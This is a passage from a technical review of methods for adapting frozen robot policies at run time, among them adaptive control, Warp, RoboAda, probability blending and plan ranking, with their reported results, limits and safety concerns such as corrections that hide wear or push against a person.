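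### Gains that drift

By the early 1980s, control theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these proofs failed under two conditions that every real machine meets: the model of the machine omits some fast motion, such as vibration in a part treated as rigid, and small disturbances never stop completely.

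These controllers change a gain k at a rate proportional to w × e, where w is a signal from the machine and e is the gap between the actual output and the desired one. A steady hum at frequency ω appears in both. If w contains c·sin(ωt) and e contains b·sin(ωt + φ), their product has an average of

(bc/2) · cos φ

This is usually not zero, so k keeps moving in one direction for as long as the hum lasts. Eventually k is large enough to excite the fast motion missing from the model, and the machine becomes unstable.

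In one simulation, the output settled into a small, steady ripple and looked normal while the gain was still drifting towards instability. Smaller disturbances delayed the failure but did not prevent it. The time to instability scales with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the failure take four times as long. A ten-minute test could therefore miss a failure that happens after an hour.

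Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The editor of the journal that published their work in 1985 noted that it had already caused years of discussion. One later response keeps the adaptive parameters within a fixed boundary. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that this works for linear systems whose full state can be measured, but their proof does not cover a legged robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

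The form of L1 control described above doesn't accumulate a gain in this way, because each estimate depends on the current prediction error. The low-pass filter also limits how much fast motion the correction can excite, but the vibrations on the Pendubot suggest that the filter still needs careful tuning for each policy.

### Warp: reshaping the command

A plain added correction shifts every command the policy might choose in a given state by the same amount. Some faults need a correction that varies with the command. A joint with sticky gears, for example, may need its small commands strengthened while its large ones stay as they are.

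*Warp* (Hirschowitz and Ramos, 2026) passes each command from a frozen policy through a curve that can stretch one part of the range and compress another. A small network sets the curve's shape from the current state. The curve always rises, so the larger of two commands stays larger after the change. It starts as a straight line that leaves commands unchanged. Unlike L1 control, Warp learns its correction by trial and error under the new conditions.

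The experiments trained policies for four simulated manipulation tasks, then changed the physics, for example by making an object five times heavier. An adapter scores 0 if it recovers none of the lost reward and 1 if it recovers all of it. Warp scored 0.88 and a plain added offset scored 0.21 when both were tuned with evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by randomly varying the adapter's weights and comparing the resulting scores.

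Much of that gap comes from how easily the method can train each network. An added offset built from the same spline curves as Warp, with the same number of weights, recovered 0.68. Reshaping the command therefore accounts for 0.20 of the gain. With PPO, a different training algorithm, Warp succeeded more often than the plain offset when lifting a peg (87.3% against 75.0%) but less often when pushing a T-shaped block (51.5% against 54.5%).

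The task on a real SO101 arm was to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. Warp and a strong learned residual each trained for 50 episodes on the robot, after 20 successful examples. In 20 test episodes, the frozen policy alone succeeded in 45%, the residual in 65% and Warp in 70%, a difference of one episode between the two adapters. Warp's successful insertions took a median of 3.25 seconds, compared with 4.65 for the residual. Hirschowitz and Ramos consider this speed difference the clearer result.

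Developers could freeze a trained Warp adapter and have it reviewed before regular use. But nobody can review in advance how it behaves during those 50 training episodes, because the adapter is still changing.

### Limits on the size of a correction

The simplest safeguard is a cap. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026), which adapts vision-language-action models, proves what it provides. If the learned correction never exceeds ε and a factor λ scales it, then the final action a stays close to the frozen policy's action a₀:

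‖a − a₀‖ ≤ λε

The cap holds however badly the correction's network behaves, and anyone who can read the two commands can check it. It limits the difference between them at each moment but not where the robot ends up. A correction capped at 0.1 metres per second can still move a robot a metre off course in ten seconds. A safety filter, covered in a later section, has to determine whether the combined action would hurt someone.

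A tight cap also prevents useful corrections. *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (2026) tests this on a microrobot that pushes a cell through a changing current. With the correction limited to 5% of its top speed, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 episodes and covered about 30% of the path on average. A 15% limit let it complete the path and gave the best overall results, ahead of a 30% limit. The right cap depends on the task, so *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a different scale for each one.

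A small correction is not enough when the frozen policy's action is far from a good one. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) gives this as a reason to drop the cap on correction size. Its second network receives the frozen policy's proposed action but can output any action instead. This removes the cap's limit on performance, but also the guarantee that the robot stays near behaviour that someone has reviewed. As a compromise, *Residual Compliant Policy* penalises large corrections, which makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out.

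Capping an adaptive controller's correction can cause errors if the predictor receives the uncapped command. In the cart example with 2 N of drag, suppose the correction is capped at 1 N. The motor then applies less force than the command given to the predictor, and the shortfall looks like more drag. The controller increases its correction, the cap blocks the increase, and the apparent drag grows again. With the settings used above, the uncapped correction climbs to almost 20 N while the motor still gets only 1 N extra. When the real drag disappears, the applied correction stays at its limit until the uncapped correction has come back down. Giving the predictor the capped command avoids the problem, and a reviewer can check for this by reading the code.

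## RoboAda: inferring how a robot's body has changed and correcting its commands

L1 adaptive control needs equations for the nominal robot, and its disturbance estimate does not identify what has changed. RoboAda, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, instead learns from recordings how the nominal robot responds to commands. It then uses the robot's motion to compare three explanations of how that response has changed. All three concern the robot's body, by which Zhang and colleagues mean the motors, the controller and any load, which together turn commands into motion.

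### Policies that plan from camera images

RoboAda corrects pretrained vision-language-action models and world-action models that control robot arms. World-action models also predict how the scene will change and choose actions that would produce that change. The walking policies behind RMA and LocoFormer were trained with reinforcement learning, but not all of these models are. According to Liu and colleagues' work on TT-VLA, developers train vision-language-action models mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a network learns to reproduce example actions, or by reinforcement learning before deployment.

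RoboAda works with either kind of policy because it needs only the policy's planned commands and the robot's own motion sensors. The policies plan commands in chunks, typically of 16. In the main tests, each command contains six numbers for hand movement and one for the gripper. RoboAda can change only the six hand-movement numbers.

A camera image doesn't show how heavy a mug is or how worn a joint is. In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied 13 physical attributes of simulated tasks, including mass, friction and joint damping. The success rate of Fast-WAM, a world-action model, fell from 91.8% to 44.2%, and that of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, fell from 76.8% to 31.6%. An expert planner first had to complete each task under the same conditions, so the tasks were possible. But the 13 attributes also include table height and camera position, so physical properties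 that the camera can't show may not account for the whole drop.

### Labels from the robot's own motion

RoboAda's first component is an inverse-dynamics model h. It takes the robot's sensor readings q from four consecutive steps and outputs the command that the nominal robot would have needed to move that way:

νₛ = h(qₛ₋₁, qₛ, qₛ₊₁, qₛ₊₂)

If the policy sends a command of 0.4 but the arm moves only as far as the nominal robot would with 0.2, the label ν is 0.2, and the pair (0.4, 0.2) is evidence that the arm responds at half strength. Each step produces such a pair without a reward or a human label, but the pair arrives two steps late because h needs the later readings.

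Zhang and colleagues trained h on 1,200 runs of the nominal robot. They randomly scaled and shifted the commands in three quarters of the chunks, so that the recordings covered more than the commands one policy tends to produce. All the recordings came from a world-action model called Cosmos Policy, but they used the same inverse model with all five policies in the main tests.

### Three hypotheses and a closed-form fit

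For each of the six movement axes, RoboAda keeps three hypotheses about how a command x produces a label ν.

| Hypothesis | Predicted label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | ν = x | The nominal robot |
| Scaled and offset | ν = ax + b | A weak motor or a constant force |
| State-dependent | ν = ax + b + w·ψ(z) | A payload that pulls only after the grasp |

In the last row, ψ(z) is a list of eight features that a small fixed network computes from the arm's state, its recent commands and its recent errors. The numbers a, b and w change while the robot runs.

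RoboAda fits them by a form of least squares that starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. If the gain a is the only unknown, the fit is

a = (β Σ γᵏxν + P) / (β Σ γᵏx² + P)

Here k is a label's age in chunks, and γ < 1 gives older labels less weight. β is larger when the labels are more reliable, and P sets how strongly the fit pulls a toward its nominal value of 1.

Suppose every label is half the command, and let S be β Σ γᵏx², the amount of evidence so far. The fitted gain is then (0.5S + P)/(S + P), which is 0.75 when S equals P and 0.55 when S is nine times P. The fit also gives the variance of the gain, 1/(S + P), which falls as evidence accumulates. RMA's latent has no such measure of uncertainty. Because the equations have an exact solution, RoboAda takes no gradient steps during use.

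Before deployment, developers use gradients to tune P, γ, the features and the starting value of β. They do this by running the method on synthetic robots, which are formulas with gains between 0.25 and 1.6, offsets of up to 0.2, delays and other faults. The command gains and offsets in the main tests all fall inside those ranges, although Zhang and colleagues say that RoboAda learns nothing in advance about the change it will meet. Their tests with heavier objects and joint friction are further from the tuning conditions, because the synthetic robots don't physically simulate either.

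### Weighting each hypothesis by its predictions

A formula with more adjustable numbers can always fit past labels at least as well as a simpler one. RoboAda therefore makes each hypothesis predict the new labels before it fits them. For hypothesis m, the score after each chunk is

Lₘ ← 0.6Lₘ + 0.25 Σ log pₘ(ν)

where pₘ(ν) is the probability density the hypothesis gave to the label that arrived. The weight πₘ is e^Lₘ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the hypotheses.

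Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "unchanged" and "gain 0.5", and they start with equal scores. If the second predicts one chunk better by 8 units of log probability, its lead is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the weight on "unchanged" drops from 0.50 to 0.12. After another such chunk, the lead is 0.6 × 2 + 2 = 3.2, and the weight is 0.04. The lead can't exceed 5 at this rate, because 40% of it fades with every chunk. If the robot returned to normal when the lead was about 5, and the evidence reversed at the same rate, "unchanged" would have a weight of 0.80 two chunks later.

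### Choosing the command

Let p be the planned command, which states how the nominal robot should move. RoboAda sends the command x* that minimizes the expected squared difference between the label it will produce and p, averaged over the hypotheses:

x* = Σ πₘ[aₘ(p − bₘ) − cₘ] / Σ πₘ(aₘ² + vₘ)

For each hypothesis, vₘ is the variance of the fitted gain and cₘ is its covariance with the offset. Suppose the weights are 0.2 on "unchanged" and 0.8 on "gain 0.5", the variance of the second gain is 0.01, and all other terms are zero. Then

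x* = (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5)p / [0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × (0.5² + 0.01)] = 0.6p / 0.408 ≈ 1.47p

If the gain were known to be exactly 0.5, the command would be 0.5p / 0.25 = 2p. The smaller command of 1.47p is a compromise that moves the arm about 74% of the planned distance if the gain is 0.5 and overshoots by 47% if the arm is unchanged. Greater uncertainty shrinks the correction further. With a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the command is 1.25p.

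RoboAda sends the first chunk as planned, clips every command to the robot's permitted range, and keeps the denominator at 0.09 or above. Without an offset, this minimum limits the factor multiplying a command to about 3.3, whatever the weights. A reviewer can confirm these limits from the code, but they are much looser than a cap of a few per cent on a residual correction. RoboAda separately tests for delays by comparing commands with motion at different time lags, then skips the part of each chunk that would arrive too late.

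### Results against seven rivals

Zhang and colleagues tested five frozen policies in LIBERO, a simulated set of 40 tabletop tasks. They applied eleven shifts, including commands at 30% or 50% of normal strength, a six-step delay, constant offsets, weakened joints and a hidden 35-newton payload. RoboAda raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9%, over 4,400 paired episodes per policy. Cosmos Policy improved most, from 25.1% to 73.2%, while π0, another vision-language-action model, improved least, from 28.8% to 55.7%.

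In another test, every movable object was made 100 times heavier without changing its appearance. LIBERO's objects are unusually light, so the median mass rose from 23 grams to 2.3 kg. Cosmos Policy's success rate fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, and RoboAda raised it to 76.5%. With objects 200 times heavier, the correction helped less, raising success from 36.8% to 45.0%.

The next table compares RoboAda with seven other adaptation methods, using Cosmos Policy under seven of the eleven shifts. The figures are success rates in per cent.

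| Method | What adapts during use | Weak or soft actuation | Contact, load or weak joints | All seven shifts | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Nothing | 42.1 | 26.3 | 33.0 | 95.0 |
| TTT layer | A linear layer | 21.3 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| AdaJEPA | Last layer of a forward model | 46.3 | 35.0 | 39.8 | 93.8 |
| Sandwich-Residuals | Input and output corrections | 39.6 | 44.7 | 42.5 | 87.5 |
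| RMA-style encoder | A latent, without gradients | 57.1 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 90.0 |
| JEPA-TTT | A forward model | 35.0 | 53.4 | 45.5 | 86.3 |
| ALRA | A scale and offset | 56.7 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 95.0 |
| GrBAL | A dynamics network | 38.8 | 62.5 | 52.3 | 81.3 |
| RoboAda | Weighted hypotheses | 73.8 | 66.6 | 69.6 | 95.0 |

Zhang and colleagues re-implemented all seven competing methods because none was designed for policies that output chunks. They gave each method the same labels and delay test as RoboAda. This makes the comparison of adaptation rules fair, but the original developers might have tuned their methods better.

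The RMA-style result of 44.8% is weak evidence of how well RMA works on a walking robot. Kumar and colleagues trained their walking policy to use the latent, whereas here the policy is frozen and the latent only adjusts the policy's commands.

RoboAda also outperformed GrBAL, the best competing method, on four other sets of starting positions, succeeding in 70.0–73.4% of episodes compared with 52.1–56.8% for GrBAL. Its lead was smaller when the researchers simulated joint friction and errors in the controller's compensation for gravity. RoboAda averaged 75.3% success on those tests and GrBAL 68.7%, but GrBAL did better when both faults were present (62.5% against 55.0%).

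### Harm to an unchanged robot

An adapter runs all the time, even when the robot has no fault. On the unchanged robot, GrBAL lowered Cosmos Policy's success rate from 95.0% to 81.3% and Fast-WAM's from 86.3% to 61.3%. RoboAda did not lower Cosmos Policy's success rate in this comparison, and its largest reduction was with Fast-WAM, from 86.3% to 82.5%.

Whether an adapter is worthwhile depends on how often the robot is in a changed condition. With Cosmos Policy, GrBAL gains 19.3 points when there is a shift and loses 13.7 when there isn't, so it raises overall success only if shifts like these affect more than about 42% of episodes. With Fast-WAM, RoboAda gains 20.5 points and loses 3.8, so it breaks even at about 16%.

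Much of the risk comes from treating random error as a real change. Zhang and colleagues ran two of RoboAda's hypotheses individually with Cosmos Policy to test whether the weighting prevents this mistake.

| Disturbance | Frozen policy | Scaled and offset only | State-dependent only | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offsets | 72.7 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Random errors averaging zero | 58.9 | 50.9 | 31.2 | 62.8 |
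| One sudden push | 44.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 61.0 |
| Eleven physical shifts | 26.7 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 75.6 |

With lasting physical changes, a single hypothesis does as well as all three. The weighting pays off when the disturbance is random or brief.

Ordinary least squares shows why a lone hypothesis suffers from noise. If n labels contain only random errors with variance σ², and someone fits k numbers to them, the expected squared error on the next label is roughly

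σ²(1 + k/n)

For a single chunk of 16 labels, the error grows by about 12% with the scaled-and-offset hypothesis, which has two numbers per axis, and by about 62% with the state-dependent one, which has ten. RoboAda's prior and its use of older labels reduce these increases, but their order matches the table. RoboAda then applies the fitted noise to the next commands, so the robot moves wrongly in response to an error that has already passed.

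*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler correction, which failed in the same way. The correction subtracted the average gap between commanded and actual motion in one chunk from the commands in the next. In simulations of worn and loaded arms, it lowered the frozen π0 policy's success rate from 41.7% to 23.6%. The errors caused by wear and load depended on the arm's position and recent motion, so one chunk's average was often wrong for the next.

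### Changes that the method cannot correct

RoboAda does not change the plan, so it cannot help if the plan is wrong for the scene or the instruction. Zhang and colleagues also state that it can correct only effects that a change to the commands can offset. For example, if an arm has a gain of 0.5 and commands may not exceed 1, a planned motion of 0.8 would need a command of 1.6. RoboAda sends 1, so the arm moves only 0.5.

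The method has no stability proof for the complete loop of policy, adapter and robot, and no bound on its estimation error like the one for L1 control. It also treats each axis separately, so only the learned features can represent a fault that links two axes.

A mis-zeroed joint encoder, a sensor that reports every angle with the same error, exposes a further gap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, write the situation as

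true position = command + δ

sensor reading = true position − δ

The two errors cancel, so the reading equals the command even though the arm is in the wrong place. RoboAda takes its labels from these readings, so the equations imply that it should detect no change. An offset in the motor commands alone does show up in the readings. In a simulation with two-armed robots, such an offset of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) cut Fast-WAM's success rate to 4.4%, and RoboAda raised it to 78.1%.

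Zhang, Lin and colleagues also use camera images. After a failed attempt, their model compresses the recorded images, readings and commands into a latent that adjusts the policy on the next attempt. On real arms with encoder errors, the average success rate rose from 5.0% to 46.3% after one recorded attempt. The robot has to fail before it can adapt, and the researchers reset the scene between attempts.

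RoboAda's tests were all simulated. The closest hardware evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who put a disturbance observer on a real arm. This standard component estimates execution errors from joint feedback and corrects the commands, and Zhang and colleagues compare their labels to its estimates. The observer raised π0.5's success rate on one task from 48% to 56% (from 12 to 14 of 25 episodes), while updating a small set of added weights by gradient steps raised it to 84%. RoboAda models the error in more detail than a plain observer, so it may do better on hardware, but its large gains in simulation are not yet evidence that it will.

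### What someone can read while the robot runs

RoboAda's runtime state is mostly numbers with a physical meaning. In tests with command gains of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the fitted gain reached the true value within four to six chunks. On an unchanged robot, it stayed at 1.0. A payload appeared as a downward offset that began at the grasp. An operator can log these values and compare them with a known load or a measured motor fault, a comparison that is impossible for the eight numbers in RMA's latent.

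Reviewers can also test the scaled-and-offset hypothesis systematically by simulating the robot with the gain fixed at each of a series of values. The state-dependent hypothesis is harder to test this way because it has ten numbers for each of six axes.

The readings describe effects but don't identify their cause. Reduced controller stiffness and a weak motor both appear as a lower gain. In LIBERO, each gain applies to a direction of hand movement, so a technician couldn't tell from the gains which joint is failing. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) uses a more direct format, giving each joint a number between 0 and 1 for its remaining strength. RoboAda's version for two-armed robots works in joint space and reports a gain and offset for each joint.

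World-action models offer a second signal because they predict the camera image at the end of each chunk. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual images while Cosmos Policy ran without RoboAda. They report the gap's AUROC, the probability that it is larger in a randomly chosen changed episode than in a randomly chosen normal one. The AUROC was 0.97–1.00 for altered gains, reduced stiffness, external forces, delays of at least four steps and offsets of at least 0.05, and 0.78–0.83 for payloads, which act only after the grasp.

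A high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of changed episodes and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If one episode in 100 involves a change, only about 16% of alarms will be correct. The gap should also shrink once RoboAda is running, because the correction brings the arm's motion back towards the prediction. Detecting the change then requires looking at the correction.

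### Wear that the correction hides

Suppose a motor loses 1% of its original strength every week. After 30 weeks its gain is 0.7, and RoboAda multiplies the commands by about 1.4. The arm still completes most of its tasks, failing first on motions that need more than 70% of the command range. Operators who service the arm only when tasks fail would miss months of decline. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not test RoboAda under gradual wear, but other controllers do hide faults this way.

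*Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (Sconyers, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated hovercraft that lost 20% of the thrust from one motor. When the hovercraft replayed a fixed series of commands, it missed its waypoints, and the fault was obvious after the second waypoint, but with feedback control it reached them all.

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, found the same effect on real drones. They cut pieces from the propeller blades and made 247 flights with 0%, 10% or 15% damage. At 10%, the drone flew almost exactly like an undamaged one. At 15%, it sometimes lost control in demanding conditions, and at around 30% it did so consistently. A second drone with more tolerant software could hover with 55% damage. van Beers and colleagues point out that greater tolerance only moves the instability to a higher level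 of damage.

The researchers looked for an early warning in how closely each measurement of rotor speed resembled the previous one. This similarity tends to increase as a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. It was higher for a drone with 10% damage than for an undamaged drone 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, it was higher 76% of the time. The warning was therefore weak while the flight path still looked normal.

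The controller's effort can be a clearer signal. In *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues simulated a controller under a steadily growing disturbance. The tracking error hardly changed, even when the disturbance was more than five times the largest target value, but the control signal rose clearly. They propose learning the normal relation between effort and error, and raising an alarm when the two deviate from it for long.

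RoboAda already computes a comparable quantity. An operator could, for example, require an inspection when a fitted gain stays below 0.8 for a day. But the adapter keeps its statistics per episode, so the operator would have to save each episode's fitted values to see a trend over weeks. An outside inspector could read this log without access to the policy's weights, but would need the inverse-dynamics model to confirm that the labels behind the fitted values were correct.

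### A person's push treated as a load

One of the eleven shifts is a constant 20-newton force on the robot's hand. RoboAda counts as successful if it overcomes this force and finishes the task. A person leaning on the arm could produce the same force, and none of the three hypotheses refers to people.

If a person's resistance makes the arm move 0.1 less than commanded at every step, the fitted offset becomes −0.1. For a planned motion of 0.2, RoboAda would then send 0.3 when its confidence is high, and the arm would complete the planned motion against the person's resistance. No source tests RoboAda with a person in contact with the robot, so this is also an inference, but it follows directly from the command formula. Lee and colleagues warn that higher task success with their method does not guarantee safety, and that robots near people need further evaluation and safeguards.

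The version for two-armed robots discards the label from any step in which an arm was commanded to move but didn't. This rule would stop RoboAda from learning to push harder against someone who holds the arm completely still, but it wouldn't protect someone who only slows the arm down. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a rule for the LIBERO tests.

Estimating forces from the robot's own sensors doesn't by itself separate a person from a payload. Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025), in *LiHRA*, recorded staged collisions between a person and a robot arm and estimated the contact from the difference

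external torque = measured torque − torque predicted by the robot's model

A load missing from the model adds to this difference just as a person's push does. Mehta and colleagues suspected that the estimator in their load-carrying robot registered a shifting load as a push.

Timing can help to distinguish a payload from a collision. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) describes a robot that continuously estimates the slow disturbance from an unknown payload and looks for sudden forces on top of it. It detected 99% of collisions in a set of 416 experiments, but the method assumes that contact forces rise fast. If the arm pressed someone against a table with gradually increasing force, such a detector could include that force in its payload estimate while RoboAda increased the command.

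## Steering a frozen policy towards a new objective with a second model

RoboAda corrects a robot's commands when its body changes, but it doesn't change the plan. Sometimes the body works normally and the objective changes. For example, a developer might train a walking policy for speed and get it approved, and the operator might later want the robot to use less energy. BFM-Zero could take that request as a new latent, because its policy was trained to take one as input. Most policies have no such input, so the operator has to add a second model.

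The second model can propose its own actions, which the system blends with those of the frozen policy, or rank several plans that the frozen policy proposes.

### Multiplying two action distributions

Hossain and colleagues, whose method multiplies the action probabilities of a frozen policy and a goal-dependent second network, call that network a prior. They train it on the same kind of recorded data as the policy. In a state s with a goal g, the combined policy is

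π_new(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s)^α · ρ(a | s, g)^(1 − α)

Here π is the frozen policy, ρ is the prior, and the ∝ sign means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 1 the robot follows the frozen policy, and as α falls towards 0 it follows the prior more closely. In the experiments, the goal is a list of three weights for moving forward, saving effort and staying upright. An operator changes the robot's objective by entering new weights.

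Each network outputs a bell curve for each motor command, with a mean m and a variance v. The product is another bell curve:

1/v = α/v₁ + (1 − α)/v₂

m = v · [αm₁/v₁ + (1 − α)m₂/v₂]

The precision, 1/v, is high when a network is confident. Suppose the frozen policy has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04, the prior has mean 0.8 and variance 0.16, and α is 0.5. The combined precision is 12.5 + 3.125 = 15.625, so the variance is 0.064. The mean is 0.064 × (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.32. This is closer to the frozen policy's mean than the plain average of 0.5 because the frozen policy is four times as precise as the prior.

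The weight α alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the command comes from the frozen policy. If the prior were very confident, with a variance of 0.0025, the combined mean would be 0.76. Raising α to 0.9 would only bring the mean down to 0.58, still almost two thirds of the way to the prior's choice. An operator who reads α = 0.9 as "90% approved behaviour" could be badly wrong.

### The identity with KL-regularized adaptation

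Another way to adapt a frozen policy is to look for a new one that the prior rates highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original:

minimize E[−log ρ(a | s, g)] + β · KL(π_new ‖ π)

The expectation is over actions drawn from π_new. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the frozen one.

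This looks like a different safeguard, but Hossain and colleagues show that for bell curves it gives the same mean as the product rule when

β = α/(1 − α)

In the example, α = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and both rules give 0.32, but the variance is 0.064 for the product and 0.032 for the penalized version. Hossain and colleagues give the ratio of the variances as 1 + β. Solving the expression above gives (1 + β)/β, which agrees with theirs only at β = 1. Neither ratio affects robots that always execute the mean, as theirs do.

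A supplier therefore can't offer the KL penalty as extra protection on top of the product rule. Apart from rounding errors, the penalty with β = 9 produces the same commands as the product rule with α = 0.9, so a reviewer's tests of one also cover the other.

### Results with good and bad priors

Hossain and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a two-legged runner called a half-cheetah. The frozen policies had learned by imitating recordings. The researchers ran each method for 25 episodes on each of the 12 combinations of four sets of recordings and three goals (speed, balance and efficiency).

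The best blend beat the frozen policy by 55 to 144 points in four of the 12 combinations and tied with it in five. In the other three, all with the speed goal, every blend scored lower than the frozen policy, the best of them by 291, 878 and 2,030 points. These comparisons favour the blends because they use whichever method and weight turned out to score best. With α fixed at 0.5, the product rule averaged 1,036 points against 1,507 for the frozen policy and scored lower in 10 of the 12 combinations.

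Hossain and colleagues' main finding is that a bad prior does less damage through the product rule than through other ways of using it, a result they call graceful degradation. They don't present the method as a general improvement. They compared the product rule with following the prior alone and with an additive mix, which averages the two networks' means and spreads. The frozen policy averaged 1,411 points in these runs.

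| Prior | Prior alone | Additive mix | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |
| Trained, then noise added to its weights | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Undertrained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |

The product rule did best in every row, but only the random prior left performance intact. With the noisy prior, the robot lost more than half of the frozen policy's score. Hossain and colleagues explain the protection by the low precision of a degraded prior, which gives it little influence on the result. That fits the random prior, but noise in a trained network's weights could shift the prior's mean while leaving its precision high. The rule would then protect much less, because the formula would pass the error on.

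### When the combination is worse than the frozen policy

The losses were largest where the frozen policy was already good. Hossain and colleagues repeated the tests with some policies trained partly on expert recordings and others trained on recordings of a controller that was still learning. The table gives the simulator's standard score for four of the 18 combinations.

| Robot, recordings and new goal | Frozen | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
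|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, expert, speed | 4,796 | −395 | −397 | −447 | −488 | −534 |
| Walker, expert, speed | 4,920 | 399 | 72 | 62 | 63 | 78 |
| Hopper, expert, efficiency | 1,469 | 2,562 | 1,402 | 1,619 | 1,318 | 1,031 |
| Half-cheetah, learner, efficiency | 3,310 | 1,786 | 2,097 | 2,889 | 3,926 | 3,254 |

A negative score means that the half-cheetah ran backwards, although the goal was speed. Giving the frozen policy more weight made this slightly worse. The walker fell early at every weight. The frozen policy alone (α = 1) performed well, but a setting of 0.9 failed completely, so giving the frozen policy most of the weight did not make the combination safe.

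In seven of the nine expert combinations, no tested weight matched the frozen policy. The two exceptions, one of which is in the table, were both on the hopper, and they contradict the paper's abstract, which describes all nine combinations as worse at every weight. The standard score mostly rewards forward movement, so part of the drop under the efficiency goal may be intended, but that can't explain the failures under the speed goal. With recordings from a learner, the method was less harmful, and seven of nine combinations tied with the frozen policy at α = 0.9.

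Hossain and colleagues attribute the pattern to a ceiling effect, in which a policy that already performs near its limit has little to gain and a small adjustment can destabilize it. A very poor policy doesn't benefit either. In two simulated mazes, the frozen policy never reached the target, and neither did any combination built on it.

Offline scoring would not have revealed the worst failures. For the walker's speed goal, a critic trained on recorded data rated the product at 2.90 and the frozen policy at 2.56, but in simulation the best blend fell 2,030 points short. Hossain and colleagues propose choosing α automatically by capping the KL divergence from the frozen policy, and report that this comes close to the best possible choice. They evaluated this method with an offline critic too, so the result needs confirmation in simulation.

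### Ranking the policy's own plans

Many robot policies start each decision from random noise and produce a different plan each time, so a system can sample several plans and use a second model to choose one. V-GPS, covered in the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), ranks the plans with a value function, which estimates how well each will turn out. Other methods first use a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see if the robot carries out a plan.

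Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*, describe a method of the second kind called GPC. It samples K plans from a frozen policy, predicts the outcome of each, and executes

a* = the plan aₖ with the highest R(W(I, aₖ))

where I is the recent camera images, W is the world model and R scores the predicted images. One test task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target in simulation, with the overlap between block and target as the score.

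| Method | Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, one plan | 0.642 | 0.5 |
| Best of 100 plans | 0.739 | 11.7 |
| One plan, refined in 25 gradient steps | 0.791 | 39.1 |
| 10 plans, each refined, then ranked | 0.882 | 374.1 |

The gradient steps change the planned actions and leave every network's weights fixed. When Qi and colleagues planned with the world model but without the frozen policy's proposals, the success rate stayed below 0.2. The frozen policy supplies most of the competence, and the second model chooses among its proposed actions or adjusts them. On a real robot, ranking the proposals took about 3 seconds per decision.

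*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain on a real robot arm among the 2026 results covered here. The arm had to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them in a container, with 80 trials per method. The frozen policy, π0, succeeded in 23.75% of trials. Ranking five of its plans with a world model and a progress estimator raised this to 42.5%. Adding eight simple motions to the candidates, such as "move left" or "open the gripper", raised it to 66.25%.

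More than half of the improvement therefore came from motions the approved policy had not generated. The ranking still mattered, because choosing at random from the same 13 candidates never succeeded. Each choice took about 13 seconds, long enough for a person to step into a scene predicted to be empty. Cui and colleagues also found that the progress estimator sometimes ranked a worse plan above a better one when the two outcomes looked alike from its single camera.

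*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a faster ranker that compares five plans at 15 decisions a second, using a geometric check that takes under a millisecond. It is fast because a vision-language model draws the intended path only once, at the start, so the path does not account for anything that moves afterwards. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead gets its speed from a small verifier trained on the outcomes of the frozen policy's own attempts.

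The benefit of ranking depends on the plans available. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, returned a simulated robot to the same 48 decision points and tried 16 plans from each. A random choice led to success in 68.9% of cases and a perfect choice in 79.2%. Only six of the 48 points offered both successful and failing plans, so ranking made no difference at the other 42. In full runs with four plans per decision, ranking by the policy's own value estimate raised success from 65.9% to 66.8%, a difference that could be chance.

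### How far closeness limits risk

Ranking has one property that blending lacks: every plan it executes is one that the frozen policy might have chosen anyway. This gives a simple limit. If the frozen policy proposes a dangerous plan with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent samples is dangerous is

1 − (1 − p)^K

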